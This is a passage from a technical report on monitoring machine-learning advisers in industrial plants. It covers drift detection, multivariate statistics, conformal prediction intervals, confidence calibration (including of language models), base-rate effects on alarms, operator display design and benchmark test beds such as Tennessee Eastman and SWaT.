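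If scale forms steadily and adds six cubic metres to the required flow over eighteen months, the test would usually raise an alarm within the first four months, while the recommended flow is still less than 1.5 cubic metres too low. This works only if engineers keep the original baseline, because recalculating the "normal" error every month would gradually include the error caused by scale.

These figures apply when each error is independent of the one before. In a plant, one tank of feed may last for several samples, so successive errors resemble each other. Bourazas gives an example in which a test designed for one false alarm in 200 samples produces one in 38, because half of each deviation carries over to the next sample. The standard remedy is to predict each error from the last one and run the test on the difference between the actual and predicted errors. This restores the false-alarm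 rate but slows detection. With the same carry-over, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58, and the test at h = 5 needs about 28 samples to detect it.

An alarm also does not show what caused it. Errors grow when scale builds up in the jacket, but they can also grow when the jacket is clean and the reactor is operating outside the training range. Oda criticises common error monitors for this, since anyone who retrains after every alarm is assuming real drift. Checks on the readings help to distinguish drift from operation outside the training range.

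### Unusual combinations of readings

The simplest check on the readings is a limit for each sensor, such as three standard deviations from its average. Suppose the reactor's feed flow averages 10 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and its cooling-water flow averages 42 with a standard deviation of 3. More feed releases more heat, so the two flows usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. At 14:00 the feed flow is 12 and the water flow is 48. Both are two standard deviations high, as expected when the reactor is running at a higher load. At 15:00 the feed flow is still 12 but the water flow is 36. Each reading is still only two standard deviations from its average, so both pass the check, even though the reactor is getting more feed than usual and less cooling water.

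A distance that takes the correlation into account picks this out:

T² = (x − m)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m the list of their averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. (Many texts write S for this matrix.) For two standardised readings a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to:

T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

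T² for the busy afternoon, (2, 2), is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4. For the starved reactor, (2, −2), it is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80. If the readings follow a bell curve and the averages come from a long record, 99% of pairs from normal operation have a T² below about 9.2. With all eight readings, the 99% limit is about 20. A plant that calculated T² every minute would get about 14 false alarms a day at a 99% limit. It would therefore need a stricter limit or a rule that raises an alarm only after several breaches in a row.

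Plants often have dozens of sensors that nearly duplicate one another. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, a software manual, explains that high correlation makes the matrix nearly singular, so inverting it becomes unstable. The usual solution is principal component analysis, which replaces the original readings with a few directions that account for most of the plant's variation. The method in JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart* keeps enough directions to explain at least 85% of the variation and calculates T² from those.

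T² misses deviations along the discarded directions. In the example of the two flows, the main direction is "both up or both down", which accounts for 95% of the variation. If an engineer kept only that direction, T² would be about 4 for the busy afternoon. The starved reactor is the dangerous case, but its T² would be zero, the same as for perfectly average flows, because one flow is up exactly as far as the other is down.

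The residual statistic closes this gap. It measures how far the readings lie from their closest match along the directions that the engineer kept:

Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is that closest match. Q is zero for (2, 2) and 8 for (2, −2), against a 99% limit of about 0.7. T² therefore responds to an unusually large move along familiar lines, and Q to a breakdown in the pattern. A thermometer that reads 79 °C in a vessel at 82 °C might show up in Q, since the reading no longer fits the others.

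Low values of both statistics do not prove that the training data covered a situation. If a plant makes two products under quite different conditions, the average m lies between them. A reading halfway between the two gets a T² near zero even though the plant has never run there. Engineers can avoid this by fitting a separate average and matrix for each product. A frozen transmitter can also pass both checks until the other readings are no longer consistent with its last value.

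### Disagreement among several models

Another check gives the same readings to several models and compares their recommendations. Five models that engineers fitted to different samples of the reactor's records might recommend 45, 46, 46, 47 and 46 cubic metres an hour on an ordinary day, because the records cover such conditions well. With cooling water at 27 °C, which the records do not cover, they might recommend 44, 47, 49, 52 and 58. The operator can see from the wider spread that the data are not enough to determine the right flow.

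Some recent methods need only one model. Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrain the last part of a model to contradict its own answers on new data while still answering a set of known cases correctly. On familiar data the two demands conflict, and performance on the known cases suffers. On unfamiliar data they conflict less, and the difference triggers the alarm. The method has a mathematical guarantee only for extreme shifts, and the guarantee's conditions did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a related method that, also under certain assumptions, guarantees few false alarms on harmless shifts.

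Disagreement between models has the same limit as input checks. All five models come from clean-jacket records, so if scale doesn't change their readings, all five will agree on 42 when the reactor needs 48. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a similar result for models that rank company shares. When only the relation between inputs and outcome changes, pooling the uncertainty scores of many predictions detects the change no better than chance. In a test with 10,000 images, pooled scores detected blurred and corrupted pictures well, but were exactly at chance when Sanderink changed the labels instead.

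### When the outcome arrives late

The CUSUM test needs outcomes, which a plant may have to wait for. Oda measured the effect of this delay on artificial data. With prompt outcomes, the method detected real drift 1,300 samples after it began. Detection took 2,300 samples when outcomes came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Similarly, if the reactor's laboratory took two days to report, detection would take five to six days instead of three to four. A maintenance adviser that predicts failures 30 days ahead cannot have its first complete result for a month.

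One way to detect drift sooner is to use an earlier, partial outcome. Sanderink scored 20-day forecasts before the 20 days were up and applied a cumulative sum to those partial results. Alarms came a median of 25 trading days earlier than with a slow average of complete results. That evidence comes from share prices, but the method also applies to industrial control. Within an hour of a set-point change, the reactor temperature shows whether the vessel is cooling as the model predicted. For a pump predicted to fail in a month, the maintenance team can compare predicted and measured vibration after a week. The early sign may reflect something else, such as a worn sensor mount, so the full outcome still has to confirm it.

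*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes another approach for when few outcomes have been measured, which is to estimate the missing ones with a surrogate model. In a plant, the surrogate would itself need some recent laboratory results. If engineers had fitted it only to records from when the jacket was clean, it would make the same mistake as the adviser and indicate no problem.

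T², Q and model disagreement do not depend on outcomes, so they can be used in the meantime. In Oda's experiment, late outcomes did not affect the detection of virtual drift.

### When following the advice hides the outcome

Suppose a maintenance adviser flags 100 pumps with high vibration. Without repairs, 30 of them would fail within the year. Crews repair all 100, and three fail. As with the overhauled generators, the records cannot show which of the repaired pumps would have failed without the repair.

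The harm comes when engineers retrain on such records. The data now link high vibration with a failure rate of 3%, so a new model may stop flagging these pumps, and the failures would return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem for medical risk scores. Its main remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of cases for which nobody calculates a prediction. Predictions cannot influence what happens to these cases, so their outcomes remain a fair basis for retraining. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) examines how large the group should be and advises erring on the large side, because the harm can grow faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

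Cases in the hold-out set do not benefit from the advice. This might be acceptable for cheap pumps with a spare alongside, but hardly for a generator that supplies a hospital, where inspecting the removed parts is safer.

Random assignment also needs enough cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study how to detect whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. If the outcome has probability a in one group and b in the other, they estimate the minimum number of cases per group as:

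N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The 3.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 30% of pumps fail without the action that the prediction triggers and 10% fail with it, N is about 31. If the rates are 10% and 8%, N is nearly 1,600, which is more than most plants could supply. With N cases, a real difference reaches the threshold only about half the time, so a dependable test needs roughly twice as many.

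The reactor adviser has a milder form of the problem. If an operator enters the recommended flow of 46 and the vessel behaves well, nobody learns whether 43 would have worked as well with less water. The owner could hide the advice on randomly chosen shifts while still recording it, or let operators vary the flow by one cubic metre either way within a range process engineers have approved. Either method would show how the reactor responds to flows the adviser did not recommend.

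### When retraining makes a fault look normal

Retraining is the obvious response to real drift. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, describes two common policies. Engineers retrain either on a fixed schedule, such as daily or weekly, or when a monitoring figure stays above its threshold for several periods in a row. Both can fail if the recent data contain a fault.

Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads a further 0.25 °C low each month, and engineers refit the model and its alarm limits monthly. Each new version matches the faulty thermometer as it was a few weeks earlier, so the discrepancy never grows large enough to raise an alarm. After a year the display shows 79 °C when the vessel is at 82 °C, yet every statistic is within its limits. An intruder who altered the historian's records equally slowly could also avoid detection. Retraining on a trigger is no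 safer in this respect, because it can teach the model that a fault is normal and so stop a genuine alarm.

Engineers therefore need to find the cause before they retrain. A technician can compare the thermometer with a calibrated instrument and replace it if it has drifted. The owner should also keep a fixed set of reference cases with answers that process engineers have verified. Neither the retraining software nor anyone who can edit the historian should have access to these cases. Engineers must test each new version on them before it replaces the old one, and keep the old one available in case the new one fails.

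The reference cases cannot serve as an automatic pass mark, because a model correctly retrained for a scaled jacket will recommend 48 where the clean-jacket answer was 42. Someone who knows the jacket's condition has to decide whether the difference is an improvement or a fault.

A more cautious approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a small, bounded correction to its output. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, pointing out that changing a validated industrial model invalidates its certification. At the start of each operating period, a language model uses shift logs and maintenance records to identify which of five kinds of mismatch is likely, such as a fixed sensor offset or a change in the upstream feed. Process data and late laboratory results then refine the estimate. If the evidence is thin or contradictory,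 the system shrinks the correction or returns to the original model.

This limits the damage that a bad update can do, but a correction can hide a fault. If the system adds three degrees to a failing thermometer's readings without alerting anyone, the advice improves and nobody replaces the thermometer. The owner would have to log the size of every correction and send a technician once one exceeds, say, one degree.

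## Theory: what a stated confidence can and cannot tell an operator

Engineers can run drift and range checks in the background. The operator sees a recommendation of 46 cubic metres an hour, marked "confidence 93%", and has a few minutes to decide whether to follow it.

The 93% can be interpreted only once someone defines a right answer. Suppose the reactor's process engineers count a recommendation as right if it is within three cubic metres an hour of the flow the reactor turns out to need. The adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 93% of the recommendations it makes with 93% confidence should be right.

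### Grouping recommendations by stated confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use the standard check. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. For 500 of the reactor adviser's recommendations, the result might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Average stated | Right | Gap (points) |
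|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 40 | 65% | 24 (60%) | 5 |
| 70–79% | 60 | 75% | 42 (70%) | 5 |
| 80–89% | 100 | 85% | 75 (75%) | 10 |
| 90–99% | 300 | 94% | 246 (82%) | 12 |

The adviser is overconfident in every band. Weighting each gap by the number of recommendations in its band gives the expected calibration error, (40×5 + 60×5 + 100×10 + 300×12) / 500 = 10.2 percentage points.

A confidence band with few recommendations gives only weak evidence. With 40 recommendations, chance alone can move the share of right answers by about 15 points either way, so the five-point gap in the lowest band may be due to chance. With 300, the margin is about four points, so the 12-point gap is real. At three laboratory results a day, 500 outcomes take five and a half months to collect, and scale may have built up in the jacket by then.

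A confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an operator choose which recommendations to check. Suppose adviser A is right 80% of the time and always shows 80%. Adviser B is also right 80% of the time, but it shows 95% for half its recommendations and 65% for the other half, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's figure shows which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and A scores 0.160 while B scores about 0.138.

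Engineers can often correct overconfidence without refitting the model. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. If "bearing damage" scores three points higher than the only other diagnosis, the usual conversion gives it a probability of 95%. With T = 2, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points and the probability drops to 82%. The ranking of the diagnoses stays the same. Engineers choose T on one set of past cases and check it on another, so the correction becomes less reliable as the plant's current behavior departs from those cases.

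### Noise in the plant and gaps in the data

Noise and a lack of training data can both lower an adviser's confidence. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, arises when, for example, the feed's composition varies slightly from hour to hour and no sensor measures it. The right flow for the same eight readings might then be 44 cubic metres an hour on one occasion and 48 on another. More records of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty, but a new composition sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data for the current conditions, such as cooling water arriving at 27 °C, and records from a few hot weeks would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements.

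The operator needs to know whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from a lack of data. Engineers can estimate the safety margin needed for noise from past errors, but those errors may be a poor guide when data is lacking.

If the two sources are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. For example, the noise might have a standard deviation of 2 cubic metres an hour. On an ordinary day, the recommendations of the five models from the previous section have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the total is √(2² + 0.7²) = 2.1. On a day when the water is at 27 °C, they have a standard deviation of 5.3, and the total is 5.7. A display based only on noise would show 2 on both days.

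*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of putting a 95% interval around a prediction, using seven engineering datasets. One method that models only noise covered 88% of outcomes under familiar conditions and 40% in the hardest tests, which used conditions with little or no training data. Groups of five neural networks disagreed more where they were wrong, but not enough to reach 95% coverage, and their intervals covered 60% of outcomes. Another method covered every outcome for a ship's gas turbine at high speed, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of values in the data, which is too wide for an operator to use.

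### An interval with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval and needs very few assumptions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out a version that works for any model. For the reactor adviser it goes as follows:

1. Engineers hold back n past cases, here 99, and fit the model without them.
2. For each held-back case they calculate the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
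3. They rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They choose a, the share of misses they can accept, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest error, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a = 0.1 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they take the 90th.
5. That error becomes the half-width of the interval. If it is 3.3 cubic metres an hour, the display shows 46 ± 3.3, or 42.7 to 49.3.

If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The interval therefore contains the needed flow with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model produces a wide interval.

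A higher confidence level requires more held-back cases: at least nine for a 90% interval, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the formula calls for an error beyond the end of the list, and no finite interval can be guaranteed at that level. Coverage also depends on which cases the engineers happened to hold back. With 99 cases, one plant's 90% interval may cover anywhere from about 83% to 95% of future outcomes.

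The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of cases, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) stresses. Suppose the reactor spends 90% of its time in steady operation, where the interval covers 94% of outcomes, and 10% in start-up, where it covers 54%. The average coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, as guaranteed, but the interval misses nearly half of the outcomes during start-up. Engineers can fix this by ranking start-up errors separately, if they have enough of them.

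### When the errors grow

The guarantee assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the old and new cases are equally likely to appear in any order. In plant terms, Burger (2025) describes this in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* as a stable process that is under control. A reactor stops meeting this assumption as it ages and its behaviour changes.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two. The half-width of the 90% interval is then 1.645 × 2 = 3.3. If a worn valve doubles the standard deviation to four, the same half-width is only 3.3 / 4 = 0.82 standard deviations, which covers about 59% of outcomes. The interval then misses 41% of outcomes instead of 10%, while the display still shows 90%. A lasting error in one direction can lower coverage further. If scale buildup raises the needed flow by six cubic metres and the standard deviation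 stays at two, the interval covers only about 9% of outcomes.

Lawal and colleagues found the same failure in recorded and simulated data. Under familiar conditions, conformal methods with a 95% target covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. In the hardest tests, average coverage for the 11 methods that always gave an interval fell to between 40% and 75%. One of the milder cases was an air-quality sensor on an Italian road. Models fitted to readings from before December covered 93% to 97% of held-back hours from that period, with no sign of the drop that followed. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for one method and 86% to 93% for a conformal method.

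*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves an upper limit on the loss of coverage, based on how much the pattern of errors changes when a new case is swapped with an old one. An owner seldom knows the size of that change before the new outcomes arrive, and drift detectors don't provide it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks that faced the same disruption at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged the change in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70% and was barely related to the detectors' readings.

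An operator can test 90% intervals directly by counting how many outcomes fall outside them. If the intervals are sound, about five of 50 independent outcomes should fall outside, and there is only about a 2.5% chance that ten or more will. If coverage is actually 59%, about 20 will. At three laboratory results a day, collecting 50 outcomes takes 17 days, and until then the operator cannot rely on the stated 90%.

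Engineers can also invalidate the guarantee by the way they choose the held-back cases. Lawal and colleagues used simulated data from many turbofan engines to compare holding back whole engines with holding back random readings from all of them. The random method lost two to six points of coverage on new engines, and up to 12 points in the worst stage of engine life, while its intervals were 10% to 30% narrower. A model's predictions tend to be more accurate for engines that were in its training data, so engineers testing a model for a fleet of generators should hold back whole generators.

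### Why most alarms can be false

For an adviser that raises alarms, the operator wants to know how likely it is that an alarm is true. That depends on how common faults are. Suppose an adviser checks pumps, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault. It detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 involve a fault, and the adviser detects 95 of them.
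- 99,900 involve a healthy pump, and the adviser raises 999 false alarms.
- Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are true, or about 9%.

An operator who reads "95% detection" as "95% sure" overestimates the chance that an alarm is true by a factor of ten. If the supplier tested the same adviser on equal numbers of faulty and healthy pumps, 99% of its alarms in that test were true. A confidence figure calibrated on such a test set will be far too high in the plant, where faults are much rarer. The advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to compare false positives with the base rate is therefore especially important for rare faults.

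Better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are true, which is still about 9% at 100% detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead raises that share to 49%. Adding a second check with the original error rates would raise it to 90%, provided that the two checks make mistakes independently. Running the model again on data from the same frozen transmitter would not be an independent check, but a technician's reading from a handheld vibration meter might be.

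An alarm that is correct 9% of the time may still be worth having. It takes about 11.5 inspections on average to find one fault. If each inspection costs €200, the owner pays €2,300 to avoid a failure that could cost €100,000.

### What one percentage leaves out

A stated confidence of 93%, even if calibrated, describes a group of past cases, most of which had working sensors and familiar conditions. The operator also needs five facts about the current case, each of which a tester can check. One is whether conditions are outside the validated range, meaning the range in which the owner has tested and accepted the adviser.

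| Information | What the operator should see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing inputs | Which reading is old or absent, and since when | Freeze and remove each of the eight readings in turn, and time the warning |
| Range warning | Which condition is outside the validated range | Replay ordinary days and days with water at 27 °C, and count false and missed warnings |
| Model version | Which version gave the advice, and when it passed its tests | Load an older version on a test server, and check that the display and log change |
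| Alternatives | Other plausible answers, and how close they are | Use cases with a close rival, and count how often the list includes the right answer |
| Consequence of being wrong | What would happen, and how soon | Enter the wrong answer in a simulator, and compare the result with the display |

The consequence of an error can matter more than the stated confidence. At 93% confidence, the adviser is wrong 7% of the time. If an error wastes €20 of water, the expected loss is €1.40 per recommendation. If it spoils a €50,000 batch, the expected loss is €3,500, so a five-minute check is well worth the operator's time.

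*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026), a paper from the PSAM risk-assessment conference, presents a fuller display for AI diagnoses. Cho and Lee analysed the steps by which operators recognise and assess an abnormal situation, and derived seven kinds of information to display: the alert, the diagnosis, other candidate diagnoses, the reasons, the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, whether the conditions for entering the matching procedure are met, and whether the sensor signals are valid.

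The screen always shows the alert, the leading diagnosis and the procedure conditions. Operators can open other information when they need it, such as by selecting a plant system to see its readings and trends. A warning about a faulty signal appears only when there is a fault.

The design covers inputs, alternatives and urgency well. But its seven categories include neither the model version nor a warning that inputs are outside the training range, although Cho and Lee caution that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably there. The display also hides the candidates' confidence levels until the operator selects the leading diagnosis. If two diagnoses stand at 48% and 45%, an operator in a hurry sees only the name of the first, in a yellow panel, with no sign that the second is close. Cho and Lee have not yet evaluated the display with operators.

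### Language models' stated confidence

An owner might also ask a language model to diagnose a pump from maintenance notes and to state how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this stated confidence is just generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Its experiments found a well-calibrated signal inside the models of whether an answer was right, but the stated confidence was almost unrelated to that signal. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal signal reduced the calibration error.

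In practice, calibration varies widely by model and task. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence but had about a 10% chance of being right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing every time and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than guessing.

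Stated confidence still does not always match accuracy in newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about folders of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 gave every answer a confidence above 90%, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. For Claude Fable 5's answers in the same confidence range, stated confidence was 94.5% and accuracy was 95%. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's stated confidence was still 93.5%, but its accuracy was 89%. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their wording, so the real gaps may be smaller.

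The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its ranking was still useful, since it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. In contrast, the four forecasting agents in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) were underconfident, as their favourites won more often than their stated probabilities implied.

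No general correction, such as subtracting ten points, would fit all these results. The owner therefore has to build the table of confidence bands from the plant's own cases and rebuild it whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Five extra items beside every recommendation could overload an operator already dealing with alarms. Showing details on request, as Cho and Lee do, helps only if the operator has time to ask for them. A simpler display would withhold doubtful advice and show the rest without caveats.

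How many right recommendations a confidence cutoff removes depends on how well confidence separates right from wrong. If the reactor adviser in the first table withheld every recommendation with a stated confidence below 90%, operators would avoid 59 wrong recommendations but lose 141 right ones. Of the 300 that remained, 54 would still be wrong. Stated confidence from a language model may be an even weaker filter. In Sánchez's test with irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a stated confidence had a confidence of 80% or more. Under a revised grading, the share was about half.

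A filter based on the inputs can be stricter. Lawal and colleagues tested a conformal method that gives more weight to past cases resembling the current one, and gives no usable interval when there are too few of them. In the hardest tests, it gave no usable interval for 85% of cases on average. When it was trained on a power plant's cooler hours and tested on the hottest, that share was 95%, and 93% of the remaining intervals contained the true value. For concrete older than any in the training data, the share was 97%, and only 67% of the remaining intervals contained the true value. Like any input check, such a filter can also miss a scaled jacket.

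Withholding a recommendation is often correct, but it happens in a heatwave or during an unfamiliar fault, when operators also have the least experience to draw on. Lawal and colleagues point out that withholding an answer hands the decision to someone else, and that doing so more often adds to the operating burden. They recommend planning a response for these cases, such as a cautious default, an extra margin, a human review or a new measurement. The reactor's screen could show "No recommendation: cooling water above 22 °C" with a default flow that process engineers have approved. A blank space on a maintenance screen would be dangerous because a technician could take it to mean that the pump is healthy. The software should also log the advice it withheld, so that engineers can check how much of it was right and adjust the threshold.

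## Tests of models on simulated plants and recorded data

Researchers test models on simulated plants and on recordings from real equipment, because they cannot repeatedly overheat a working reactor to see whether a model gives a warning. In a simulation, they can repeat a fault and change one condition at a time. No operator takes part. Most of the tests examine models that detect or identify faults rather than models that recommend set-points, because public data rarely show what the right set-point would have been.

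### The main test beds

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant in which a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper turn four gases into two liquid products and a by-product. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) traces it to a 1993 benchmark for control engineers. The original was unstable because it had no feedback controllers, which later versions add.

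SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a recording from a water purification plant that *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes as scaled down but fully operational. It covers seven days of normal running and four days of attacks. WADI is a similar recording from a water distribution test bed, and HAI comes from a test bed that connects real control hardware to simulated equipment. The counts below for SWaT and WADI come from *Beyond Sharing* (2023), and those for HAI from Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*

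| Test bed | Variables | Contents | Missing for a test of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 52 | 28 faults, six operating modes | Standby equipment, limits on operator actions, separate protective interlocks |
| SWaT | 51 | 495,000 normal records, then 449,919 of which 12% are anomalous | Seasons, years of wear, any response to advice |
| WADI | 123 | 784,517 normal records, then 172,801 of which 6% are anomalous | As for SWaT |
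| HAI | 79 | Normal periods, then test periods with about 2% of moments under attack | As for SWaT |

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) point out in *OperAItor* that simulators like Tennessee Eastman lack interlocks and standby pumps. Without these, a tester cannot find out whether an action would have prevented a shutdown. Recorded data has a more basic limit because it cannot respond to a model's recommendations. If a model recommends more cooling water, the recorded temperature does not change, so the tester cannot tell whether the advice would have worked.

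### New operating modes

Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested autoencoders as detectors on three Tennessee Eastman modes, which make the two products in ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. Autoencoders are networks that compress the readings and then try to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar state. One autoencoder learned from all three modes, and three others learned from one mode each. Islam and Carden trained the autoencoders on two thirds of the normal data and tested them on the rest, along with all the faults.

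On ordinary faults, the pooled model had an F1 score of 0.46 and the single-mode models averaged 0.53. F1 combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of anomalies detected, and a perfect detector scores 1, so neither result is good. The gap was much wider when the plant changed mode without notice. The single-mode models detected every change, but the pooled model detected only two of nine changes from the 50:50 mode to the 10:90 mode, its worst pairing. The paper's abstract presents this 77.8% miss rate as if it covered all the changes.

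The pooled model had worked as trained. Its training data included the 10:90 mode as normal operation, and it had no input showing which product the plant was supposed to be making. If the reactor made two products, its adviser would need the current product as an input, and a tester should try entering the wrong product.

An operating mode that the model has not learned from is a harder test. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) tested whether a model could distinguish 28 Tennessee Eastman faults and the healthy state in six modes. With no adaptation to the mode under test, the model's accuracy averaged 79%, ranging from 67% in the hardest mode to 89% in the easiest. The average would overstate the model's accuracy for a plant that spends most of the year in the hardest mode.

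### Gradual drift

Shi and colleagues ran five existing detectors on each of the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets. Each detector learned from a recording of normal operation, then processed a later recording that included attacks. The researchers converted each detector's errors into a single distance, similar to T², and set an alarm limit that 1% of the training moments exceeded. On the later SWaT recording, four of the five detectors raised alarms in about 80% of normal moments, while the fifth did so in 1.3%.

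For the detector that Shi and colleagues examined most closely, the distance rose gradually during the SWaT recording, jumped in a single step on WADI and stayed level on HAI. One remedy is to recalculate every hour what counts as normal, using a recent 12-hour window. They measured the effect by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 for guessing).

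Average AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates to all 15 combinations, and 0.809 when the researchers updated only the seven whose distances had stayed high for most of the recording. The other eight all got worse when updated, one by 0.369.

Updating can also hide an attack. One attack in SWaT lasts ten hours, long enough for the hourly updates to count it as normal, and this cut one detector's AUC from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing the updates while alarms were unusually frequent raised it to 0.802. But the rule for choosing when to update needs the complete recording, so a plant could not apply it live in this form. The rule also worked poorly on short chemical batches, where only five of the 17 recordings it selected improved.

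### Missing and faulty sensors

*Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) cites several studies in which the ranking of models on clean data did not hold under real conditions, including failed sensors. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), almost every published evaluation of models for fusion experiments assumes complete, clean data. In practice, recording systems start late and leave gaps of 10% to 16% of the signal history. Heat and electromagnetic interference also damage sensors just before a plasma disruption, when their readings matter most, and a test that deletes readings at random would not reproduce that pattern.

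*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) reports results by type of fault, though for vehicles rather than a plant. The researchers injected faults at engine speeds left out of training. The system issued a diagnosis for 77% of the faulty groups of readings, and 92% of those diagnoses were correct.

| Injected fault | Share of diagnoses that were correct |
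|---|---|
| Added noise | 99.98% |
| Constant offset | 96.4% |
| Intermittent zero readings | 96.0% |
| Readings capped at a maximum | 65.2% |
| Readings scaled by a wrong factor | 63.1% |

A capped reading is harder to notice than a sudden zero because it stays at a believable value while the true value keeps rising. The system diagnosed a fault in 6.7% of healthy groups, so if sensor faults were rare, most of its fault diagnoses would be false.

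### From the simulator to a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared detectors on a simulated process and a real plant, using the same method to construct disturbances and a declared limit on false alarms. Performance on the simulator did not carry over to the plant. In the plant data, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady operation, and none covered start-up, shutdown or trouble.

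*FactoryNet* (2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality for robots. A detector trained on an uncalibrated simulation reached an AUC of 0.61 on a real robot's motor current, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to reproduce one fault, a change in the weight the robot carried. A detector trained only on the adjusted simulation reached 0.91 to 0.98, though this result covers one fault on one robot.

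A simulator that represents the physics well can stay accurate under conditions it was not calibrated on. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) fitted its simulator to a single distillation run. Without further adjustment, the simulator predicted a fault-free run with much less heating about as accurately as the run used for fitting. An owner could check a reactor simulator the same way, by having it predict a few weeks of ordinary operation that engineers had not used to build it.

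### Forty of 41 anomalies

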